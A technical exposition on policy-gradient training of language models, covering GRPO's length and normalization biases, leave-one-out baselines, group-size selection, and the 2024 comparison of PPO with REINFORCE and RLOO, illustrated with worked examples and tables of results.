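A baseline that varies by token changes individual updates but not the expected gradient, because each prediction uses only the prompt and earlier tokens, not the token just sampled. Suppose the final reward is 1, and a value network predicts 0.4 from the prompt, 0.5 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. The advantages are then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, so the third token gets little credit for a success that was already likely. The bandit formulation has no intermediate states, so it cannot use such a baseline.

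KL penalties applied at each token have a similar effect. With $\beta=0.1$ and log-ratios to the reference model of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, the KL terms for the three tokens are −0.05, +0.02 and −0.10, and the answer also receives a final reward of 1. The bandit formulation sums all of these, so every token has a return of 0.87. The token formulation sums only the rewards from each token onward, so the returns are 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90. Earlier penalties don't depend on the token being scored, so leaving them out removes some noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average.

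This helps in reading an experiment by Ahmadian and colleagues. They compared REINFORCE on whole responses, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline, to a token-level version with a learned baseline. GPT-4 judged how often the outputs beat reference texts:

| Task and model | Whole response | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 37.9% | 36.4% |
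| Dialogue, Llama | 55.3% | 52.3% |

They concluded that modeling partial responses is unnecessary, and their results support this for the tasks they tested. But the two methods have the same expected gradient, so the differences in their results must come from baseline quality, tuning or chance. Partial responses could still contain useful information that this comparison did not detect.

A discount below 1 changes the objective. The bandit formulation has only one step, so there is nothing to discount. In the token formulation, the value of a final reward $R$, seen from the start of a $T$-token response, is $\gamma^{T-1}R$. At $\gamma=0.999$, a correct answer with a reward of 1 is worth 0.91 if it has 100 tokens and 0.37 if it has 1,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that this preference for short answers could be a simple way to control length, and note that hardly anyone has tried it. But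 the effect depends on how the reward is scaled. If wrong answers score −1 instead of 0, a 100-token wrong answer is worth −0.91 and a 1,000-token one −0.37, so the discount favors long wrong answers.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO has a similar asymmetry, although nobody designed it to control length. It averages the loss over each response's tokens before averaging over the group, which divides each response's update by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified this as a bias.

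Suppose two wrong answers to the same prompt, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, each have an advantage of −1. The policy gradient gives every token in both answers a weight of −1. Dividing by answer length changes the weight to −0.01 per token in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, the division instead favors short ones, because training reinforces each of their tokens more strongly.

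The division also undoes the proof that a baseline is harmless. On fresh data, and leaving aside GRPO's rescaling by the standard deviation, the expected update for a prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R}{|y|}\Big]-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big]$$

Without the division, the last term would be the gradient of a constant, which is zero. With the division, a positive baseline favors longer answers regardless of quality, while the first term favors short correct ones. These two effects on length cancel if right and wrong answers have the same length distribution and $b$ equals the average reward. This fits the argument in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally. The paper finds a larger effect in GSPO,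 a variant that computes probability ratios for whole responses.

Length and correctness are often correlated. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, with GRPO's averaging, wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base tended to be longer than right ones. The bias can also favor short outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes an image model for crowded scenes. Early in training, the model's shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed it toward reporting fewer objects.

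DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained base model. Its answers grew longer during training, which many researchers read as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias in GRPO's loss function may explain part of this growth. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both versions. Answers grew along with the reward in both runs, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had leveled off. Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the experiment does not measure the effect of the length division alone.

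Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, provide related evidence from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. As GRPO reduced the number of wrong answers, the average length of the remaining ones first fell and then rose substantially. Training on correct answers alone also reduced the number of wrong answers, but their length hardly changed. This suggests that the rise under GRPO did not occur merely because the remaining problems were harder and called for longer attempts. Samineni and colleagues attribute the rise to the combination of equal credit for every token and scaling by length. The three-token example suggests that only the scaling is responsible, since the unbiased gradient also gives every token equal credit when there is one final reward.

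The problem is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they list divide by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every text block has the same length.

### Other ways to add up the loss

*ARLArena* (2026) distinguishes four rules for combining token losses. The table applies them to a group of four answers totaling 2,000 tokens: the two wrong ones above and two right ones of 450 tokens each. In this example, the last rule's constant is 2,500 tokens.

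| Rule | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token answer | Total weight, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer, then across answers (GRPO) | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Average over all tokens in the group | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 and 0.5 |
| Sum within each answer, average across answers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 and 250 |
| The same sum, divided by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 and 0.1 |

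The last two rules differ only in scale, and both preserve the direction of the policy gradient. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, averages over all tokens in a group, which weights them equally. But it divides by the group's total token count, so each token in a group of long answers gets less weight than one in a group of short answers. Averaging over a large batch instead of a single group makes the divisor nearly constant and removes most of this effect.

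*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects that token averaging makes the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. If the wrong answers are longer, they dominate the loss. This is equally true of the unbiased sum, where a longer answer has more terms. The extra terms also make the gradient noisier, so *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting more variance to reduce bias.

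Experiments do not favor one averaging rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The base model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with token averaging, while the post-trained version did better on most datasets with averaging within each answer. They suggest that the post-trained model already reasons consistently and has less to gain from equal token weights. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones and found the same performance trends after removing the length bias. The averaging rule therefore seems to affect answer length more reliably than accuracy.

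### Do deterministic transitions make it a bandit problem?

A second argument for the bandit formulation, from Ahmadian and colleagues, is that appending a token is deterministic, so the whole process reduces to one choice. Samineni and colleagues similarly argue that the token formulation is "degenerate" because each state is just a record of past actions.

The two gradients would be equal even if transitions were random, because transition probabilities drop out of the policy gradient. Intermediate states can also be useful when transitions are deterministic. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, every move has a certain outcome, yet pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. Similarly, an algebra mistake in the third line of a proof can lower the chance of a correct final answer long before the answer appears. Whether a value network can detect such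 drops well enough to justify using one is an empirical question.

Determinism gives "the whole answer as one action" a clear meaning. The sampled tokens fix everything that happens in the episode, so the model's distribution over responses is also its distribution over episodes.

Samineni and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO is a form of supervised fine-tuning. They repeatedly sampled answers from the current model, raised the likelihood of the correct ones and lowered that of the wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 91.5 percent on the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, compared with 92.1 for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, the gap was larger, with 65.89 for their method and 71.43 for GRPO. But on fresh samples, their method is essentially REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. The results therefore show that GRPO is close to a very simple reinforcement learning method,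 which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

### When the environment writes part of the text

A model that searches the web, runs code or talks to a user produces only part of the transcript. Let $a_k$ be the model's output in turn $k$, $o_k$ the reply, and $h_k$ everything in the context before that turn. The probability of the episode is then

$$\prod_k\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\,P(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

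The second factor has no gradient, so training code leaves the environment's tokens out of the loss. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), observation tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". With one final reward and no discount, the gradient is still unbiased when all of the model's own tokens get the same credit.

When an agent uses tools, the model doesn't choose everything in the transcript, and the reward depends partly on luck. Suppose a search tool fails half the time, and the agent succeeds in 80 percent of episodes when it works and 20 percent when it fails. The average reward for the prompt is 0.5. With that as the baseline, a typical next step gets an average advantage of −0.3 after a failed search and +0.3 after a successful one. The shift is the same for every possible next step, so it adds noise to the gradient without biasing it. A baseline computed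 after the tool replies, 0.2 if the search failed and 0.8 if it worked, removes this noise.

Several recent methods treat each turn as an action. The environment responds to complete commands, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places a reward on the last token of each turn. In *Agent-R1* (2025), the environment can also summarize or reorganize the context between turns, so the next state may not be the previous text with new text appended.

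Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, compared token-level and turn-level actions. They argue that a token-level value network has to handle very different transitions, because most steps add one token while some add a whole block of outside text. On Sokoban, GRPO's training collapsed with both models they tried. Token-level PPO reached average rewards of 1.93 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.90 with the 7-billion one, compared with 2.29 and 3.74 for turn-level PPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the turn-level version led by only 0.01 to 0.03. The turn-level version also applied clipping to whole turns, so its gains may not come entirely from the new definition of an action.

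Discounting becomes usable again when each turn is treated as one action. Li and colleagues had to keep $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 for token-level PPO, because even a small reduction made the early tokens of a long episode almost irrelevant. At the turn level, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ worked well. In a ten-turn episode, this value of $\gamma$ leaves the first turn with 91 percent of the final reward.

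Within a turn, though, tokens still differ in how much they matter. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, first estimate an advantage for each turn and then adjust it for each token:

$$A_{k,i}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+c\,\big(A_{k,i}^{\text{local}}-\bar A_k^{\text{local}}\big)$$

Here $A_{k,i}^{\text{local}}$ is a value-network estimate for token $i$ that extends only to the start of the next turn, $\bar A_k^{\text{local}}$ is its average over the turn, and $c$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the turn's advantage is 0.5 and the local estimates for three tokens are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, then with $c=1$ the tokens get 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which still average 0.5.

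In one of their search-agent runs, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 percent of the variation in the value network's predictions within an episode. That seems to favor turns as the unit of credit. Yet in tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from the token adjustment:

| Benchmark (success on one attempt) | Token-level PPO | Same credit within each turn ($c=0$) | With token adjustment ($c=1$) |
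|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 40.85% | 41.80% | 48.08% |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 31.71% | 34.20% | 39.47% |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 7.22% | 7.88% | 9.92% |

Ren and colleagues ran each of the two turn-level settings only once, so the smallest gaps may be chance. But the token adjustment improved scores on the first two benchmarks by over five points, which suggests that something inside a response is worth modeling, at least for agents that work over many turns.

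## Baselines made from other answers to the same prompt

A baseline for a whole prompt is easier to get than a prediction for every token or turn. A trainer can rerun any prompt and average the rewards of several answers to estimate $V(x)$, the model's expected reward on prompt $x$, without a second network. A robot seldom meets exactly the same state twice, so it can't use this method.

### Three baselines without a value network

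The baseline that takes the least computation is the running average of past rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues used with REINFORCE. It needs only one answer per prompt. Its weakness is that it uses the same number for every prompt. Suppose the model solves an easy prompt 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time, and the average reward is 0.5. Every right answer then gets a weight of +0.5 and every wrong one −0.5, so the mean squared weight is 0.25. With each prompt's own success rate $p$ as the baseline, the mean squared weight would be $p(1-p)=0.09$. The extra 0.16 is the squared difference between 0.5 and the prompt's own success rate, and it only adds noise.

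*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReMax, a 2023 method that uses a baseline specific to the prompt. For each prompt, the model writes one extra response greedily, taking the most likely token at every position, and ReMax subtracts that response's reward from the reward of the sampled one. The greedy response does not depend on which response the model sampled, so the gradient stays unbiased.

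ReMax's baseline, the reward of the greedy answer, is crude when rewards are 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is wrong, the baseline is 0 and the method is REINFORCE without a baseline. If the greedy answer is right, right samples get a weight of 0 and wrong ones get −1. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, the mean squared weight is 0.5 in both cases, twice what it would be with the true success rate as the baseline. ReMax also generates a full response that it does not train on.

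The leave-one-out estimator trains on every response it generates. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied it to a network that plans routes for the travelling salesman problem. For each map, the network sampled several routes, and each route's baseline was the average result of the others. Kool and colleagues found that this needed less data for the same performance. For $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to one prompt, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the estimator is

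$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-b_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad b_i=\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), by the same three researchers, credits the idea to 2016 work by Mnih and Rezende. The researchers also tested it on an image model whose internal code has $10^{20}$ possible values. With four samples, the logarithm of the gradient's variance was 13.81 without a baseline, 8.48 with a baseline from additional samples, and 7.06 with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out thus reduced the variance more than a hundredfold compared with no baseline, without requiring extra samples. The researchers knew of no recent work on such estimators that had included leave-one-out in its comparisons.

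Ahmadian and colleagues applied the estimator to preference training in 2024 under the name RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), and it did better there than the moving average. DeepSeek introduced GRPO the same year. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

### Why leave-one-out adds no bias

Write $g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the score of response $i$. Given the prompt, the responses are independent draws from the policy, and each score averages zero. For $j\ne i$,

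$$\mathbb{E}[R_j\,g_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\;\mathbb{E}[g_i]=0$$

The baseline $b_i$ is an average of the rewards $R_j$ for other answers to the same prompt. Those answers are sampled independently of answer $i$, so subtracting $b_i$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The proof assumes that the current policy generated the answers. If an older policy generated them and the trainer clips the probability ratios, a group baseline can introduce bias.

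The plain group mean $\bar R$ breaks the independence because it includes $R_i$. The damage is easy to calculate:

$$\bar R=\frac1K R_i+\frac{K-1}{K}\,b_i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_i-\bar R=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

Including a response's own reward in the group mean shrinks every advantage in the group by the same factor. With four responses, the expected gradient is three quarters of the true one, and raising the learning rate by a third makes up for it. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean and does not divide by the standard deviation, is therefore "practically equivalent" to RLOO, as Han and Hu put it. This holds only if all groups are the same size. If a trainer discards broken responses, leaving 2 in one group and 16 in another, the factors are 0.5 and 0.94, and the smaller group loses almost half its influence relative to the larger one.

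### Two groups of four

Suppose the model answers two prompts four times each. It gets two answers right on the first prompt and one on the second:

| Advantage | Rewards (1, 1, 0, 0): right | wrong | Rewards (1, 0, 0, 0): right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group mean only | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, with standard deviation | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

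For a right answer in the first group, the other three answers have an average reward of 1/3, so its leave-one-out advantage is 2/3. In the second group, the other three answers are all wrong, so the only right answer has an advantage of 1. Each value in the second row is three quarters of the corresponding value in the first. To get the third row, GRPO divides the second row by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which multiplies the values by 2 for the first prompt (standard deviation 0.5) and by 2.31 for the second (0.433).

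The division gives every group whose rewards are not all equal the same total squared weight. In this example, the squared GRPO advantages add up to 4 in both groups. Without the division, they would add up to 1 and 0.75. The prompt with the more lopsided result therefore gains influence relative to the other.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage in the table becomes zero under all three rules. The reason is clearest when the leave-one-out estimator is written as a comparison of pairs:

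$$\frac1K\sum_i(R_i-b_i)\,g_i=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

A pair of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing. Rewards differ in 4 of the 6 pairs in the first group and in 3 of the 6 in the second. If every answer in a group has the same reward, no pair differs, so the model learns nothing from that group, although generating it took as much compute as any other.

This happens even on prompts that the model can sometimes solve. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time, a group of 4 answers has equal rewards with probability $0.1^4+0.9^4$, or about 66 percent. The probability falls to 43 percent for a group of 8 and about 0.1 percent for a group of 64. At a success rate of 1 percent, all answers in a group of 64 are wrong more than half the time.

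### The case against dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the objective, but dividing by the standard deviation does. With 0/1 rewards and a large group, the division multiplies each prompt's expected gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 10 at 1 percent or 99 percent. It is also the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$, so GRPO follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rather than that of the average success rate. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 percent, or from 98 to 99, therefore increases the objective about four times as much as raising another's from 50 to 51. Liu and colleagues removed the division in Dr. GRPO because it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions.

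Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add three objections in *REINFORCE++*. One is that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage extremely large when all the rewards in a group are similar. This is overstated, since a GRPO advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$ for a group of $K$ answers, or 1.73 for a group of four. But the division does magnify trivial differences. Reward-model scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, even if the difference of 0.01 is only noise in the reward model. This can't happen when every reward is either 0 or 1.

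They also prove that the normalized advantage is biased. Part of the proof concerns only scale, because dividing by any standard deviation changes the size of the advantage. The more serious part is that each response affects its own divisor. If the rewards are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ and response $i$ is $\epsilon_i$ above the true mean, the group's variance $D^2$ averages

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2\mid\epsilon_i]=\frac{(K-1)^2}{K^2}\sigma^2+\frac{K-1}{K^2}\epsilon_i^2$$

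For $K=4$, this is $0.56\sigma^2$ for an average response and $1.31\sigma^2$ for a response two standard deviations better. Exceptional responses thus reduce their own advantage. The third objection is that the model learns to beat other answers to the same prompt instead of reaching a high reward overall, which may encourage overfitting to easy prompts.

REINFORCE++ computes the standard deviation over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more, so that no single response changes it much. It keeps PPO's clipping and comes in two versions. The basic version subtracts the batch mean and can work with one response per prompt. Like the moving average, this baseline has the weakness of being the same for easy and hard prompts. The version for reasoning and tool use subtracts the group mean first, then normalizes over the batch. Since every prompt in the batch gets the same divisor, this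 version is close to Dr. GRPO with a learning rate that varies from batch to batch.

On chat tasks with a learned reward, the one-response version scored 46.7, compared with 46.8 for GRPO, 44.6 for RLOO and 45.1 for ReMax. GRPO and RLOO used four responses per prompt. So on these tasks a group of responses to each prompt was not necessary, at least when the batch contained many different prompts.

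On mathematics problems with a Python tool, the version with group means averaged 24.10 percent across five competition sets, and GRPO averaged 22.58 percent. About 70 percent of that gap comes from one set, AIME 2025, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024. The two methods also used different KL penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

The most extreme result comes from training on only 30 problems. GRPO reached 95.0 percent on them and 0.0 percent on first attempts at the following year's contest, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0 and 2.5 percent. The contest has 30 problems, so 2.5 percent is an average of less than one solved problem per attempt. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger set of experiments by another group, which found batch-wide normalization slightly better than per-prompt normalization.

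### The case for it

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way of choosing step sizes. When the model almost always or almost never solves a prompt, the success rate changes slowly with the weights and its slope is nearly constant, so a large step is fairly safe. When the success rate is around 50 percent, the slope can change quickly, and a large step may overshoot. A standard step size in optimization theory is one over the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

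They prove the connection for a simplified model in which each question has a single correct response and the logits are linear in the weights. In this model, the curvature of prompt $i$'s success rate at the current weights is at most $4X^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$, where $X$ bounds the size of the features. Because a step changes the weights, they also bound the curvature over a small neighborhood around the current weights. That second bound is proportional to the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, which GRPO divides by. The first bound alone would suggest dividing by the variance.

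GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than REINFORCE if gradients are exact, gradients from different prompts do not interfere, and the standard deviation of the rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4 when its success rate is 20 or 80 percent, so the last condition holds when most prompts are clearly hard or easy.

Ge and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems with eight responses per prompt. All versions subtracted the group mean and used the same optimizer, so only the divisor differed:

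| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

These are averages over three runs, with a spread between runs of 0.4 to 1.5 points. The versions performed alike for the first 100 steps, when the prompts that produced any gradient had similar success rates. As success rates became more varied, the version that divided by the group's standard deviation did better than the one that didn't. It led by about 7 points on the hard problems at step 300, though the lead later narrowed.

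With a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 68 percent of its training problems, the benefit disappeared. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gave 85.9 percent, dividing by the batch's gave 85.4, and not dividing gave 86.1, while the spread between runs was 0.6. Few prompts still produced a gradient, and those that did were similar in difficulty. Small groups also limit the effect. With eight responses and 0/1 rewards, a group with both right and wrong answers has between one and seven right, so division can weight one such group at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. With 64 responses, the limit is about 4.

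For 0/1 rewards, this is better evidence about the divisor than the tool-use comparison in *REINFORCE++*, because only the divisor changed between the versions. It supports a modest benefit for a small model on problems of mixed difficulty. The objection that the division can magnify noise in learned rewards remains.

Ge and colleagues also found a way to keep the adaptive steps without changing the objective. Their variant, IS-GRPO, picks prompts with probability proportional to their estimated standard deviation and then divides by the standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average:

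$$\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla p_i}{\sigma_i}=\frac{1}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\sum_i\nabla p_i$$

The expected update again points along the gradient of the average success rate. Prompts that the model always or never solves also rarely enter the batch, which reduces how much the model has to generate. In the 7-billion-parameter test, IS-GRPO scored 87.1 percent, one point higher than the version without division.

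### How many answers per prompt?

A leave-one-out baseline averages $K-1$ rewards, so it misses $V(x)$ by a random amount with variance $\text{Var}(R)/(K-1)$. The mean squared advantage is therefore

$$\text{Var}(R)+\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{K-1}$$

On a prompt with a 50 percent success rate, the variance of a response's reward minus the mean reward of the other responses is 0.50 for two responses, 0.33 for four and 0.254 for 64. It would be 0.25 if the baseline were the prompt's exact expected reward, $V(x)$. Even a perfect prediction of $V(x)$ could remove only the variance above 0.25, so combining the group baseline with a learned one helps little when groups are large.

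A larger group improves the baseline, but on a fixed budget it means fewer prompts. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a way to analyze this trade-off by identifying the pairwise form of the gradient as a U-statistic, a type of average over all pairs in a sample. Known results about U-statistics split the error into a part that would remain with a perfect baseline and a smaller part that comes from estimating the baseline. The smaller part is negligible at a group size of 64, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeekMath.

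In November 2026, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, turned this into a rule for choosing the group size. For $B$ prompts with $K$ responses each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BK}+\frac{c_3}{BK(K-1)}$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, $c_2$ is the noise between responses that a perfect baseline would leave, and $c_3$ is the noise from estimating the baseline. If the total number of responses $N=BK$ is fixed, the error becomes

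$$\frac1N\Big(c_1K+c_2+\frac{c_3}{K-1}\Big),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives the best group size:

$$K^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

Gong and colleagues estimated the ratio $c_3/c_1$ on five tasks, 150 steps into training. It was 7 for converting numbers between bases, 28 for decimal arithmetic, 41 for prime factorization, 291 for GSM8K and 507 for DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of harder mathematics problems. The best group sizes are then about 4, 6, 7, 18 and 24. Putting their estimates into the formula also shows how much a poor choice costs:

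| Responses per prompt | Error on GSM8K, relative to the best size | Error on base conversion, relative to the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 64 | 1.10 | 5.18 |

On GSM8K, anything from 8 to 64 responses per prompt is within 10 percent of the best, which may explain why sizes found by trial and error have worked well enough. On base conversion, 64 would waste most of the budget.

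The best group size also changes during training, so Gong and colleagues estimate it from a separate pilot sample at the start, at step 25 and then every 50 steps. Because $c_1$ is small, its usual unbiased estimate can be zero or negative, which would call for the largest group allowed. Their version adds a penalty for uncertainty to discourage such extreme choices. The method lengthened training by 7 to 10 percent.

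With Qwen3-8B, the adaptive method averaged 45.14 percent on ten mathematics benchmarks. Fixed group sizes of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 averaged 40.81, 43.68, 44.20, 41.39 and 44.47 percent. The dip at 32 does not fit a smooth error curve with a single minimum, so chance probably shifts these averages by a few points. That makes the adaptive method's lead of 0.67 points over the best fixed size weak evidence. The analysis leaves out clipping, the Adam optimizer and GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

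Generating responses accounts for most of the computation in this kind of training, so a group of 16 takes far more computation per prompt than a single response with a moving average. The trainer also can't compute any advantage in a group until the last response is finished. If 5 percent of responses run very long, independently of one another, a group of 4 contains at least one of these 19 percent of the time, a group of 16 does 56 percent of the time, and a group of 64 does 96 percent of the time. The wait matters less if the whole batch has to finish before the next update anyway. For agents that use tools, every member of the group also needs its own copy of the environment in the same starting state, which is easy to provide for a Python sandbox and much harder for a live website.

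## The 2024 case against PPO in preference training

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO is poorly suited to training language models on human preferences, because it was built for problems that pretrained models mostly don't have. They proposed going back to REINFORCE and its leave-one-out version, RLOO, which computes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. They reported that both methods beat PPO in every test.

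### What they compared

PPO was the standard method at the time. Its best-known rival, direct preference optimization (DPO), avoids reinforcement learning. DPO trains directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers. Its loss is the same as the one for InstructGPT's reward model, with the policy's own log-ratio in place of the score:

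$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) keeps the reward model. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and supervised training then raises the likelihood of the one with the highest reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared DPO, RAFT and PPO with three simpler policy-gradient methods:

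- RLOO, with two or four answers per prompt;
- REINFORCE on whole responses, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline;
- "vanilla policy gradient", which treats each token as an action and uses a value network only as a baseline.

The experiments used two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with human-written summaries, plus 93,000 comparisons between summaries. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) contain 112,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, was trained on both datasets, and Llama, with 7 billion, was trained only on the dialogues.

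The texts were short, with a context length of 512 tokens. Prompts longer than 448 tokens for summaries or 348 for dialogues were dropped, so the longest remaining prompts left room for answers of only 64 and 164 tokens, respectively. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with a reference, which was the human summary for TL;DR and the dataset's preferred answer for HH.

### Taking PPO apart

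Ahmadian and colleagues also changed PPO's components one at a time while training Llama on the dialogues. They tried values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 for λ, which sets how much PPO relies on the observed reward rather than the value network's predictions. The reward fell each time they lowered λ. They attribute this to how concentrated the starting policy was, with about 60 percent of its probability on the most likely token and over 90 percent on the top 16.

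Clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in a batch on average, for every combination of model and dataset. Turning it off did not hurt training, and also removing the probability ratio slightly improved it, if anything.

This result is unsurprising because Ahmadian and colleagues took only two gradient steps per batch, and at the first step every ratio is 1, apart from rounding errors. The experiment therefore shows that clipping is unnecessary when the data is almost fresh.

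### The win rates

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the reference, along with the average length of the answers for Llama:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per answer (HH, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RAFT, four answers | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
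| RAFT, two answers | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

RLOO with four answers per prompt beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. But over the same number of training steps, it generated four times as many answers as a method that samples one per prompt. REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient are fairer comparisons with PPO because they use one answer per prompt.

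Ahmadian and colleagues report that vanilla policy gradient beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent, but the gaps in their table are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points. The gaps between REINFORCE with a running average and PPO are 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points, so the reported 3.2 matches neither method.

That discrepancy is trivial, but a gap of about 3 points could also be chance. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates near 70 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. This accounts only for the choice of test prompts, and training adds more randomness. Ahmadian and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, but one of their results suggests that training randomness matters. On the Pythia dialogues, RLOO scored 47.6 percent with two answers per prompt and 43.7 percent with four, although four answers provide more data and a better baseline.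 PPO's deficit on summaries is smaller than that difference. Its deficit on dialogues, especially with Llama, is much harder to explain by chance.

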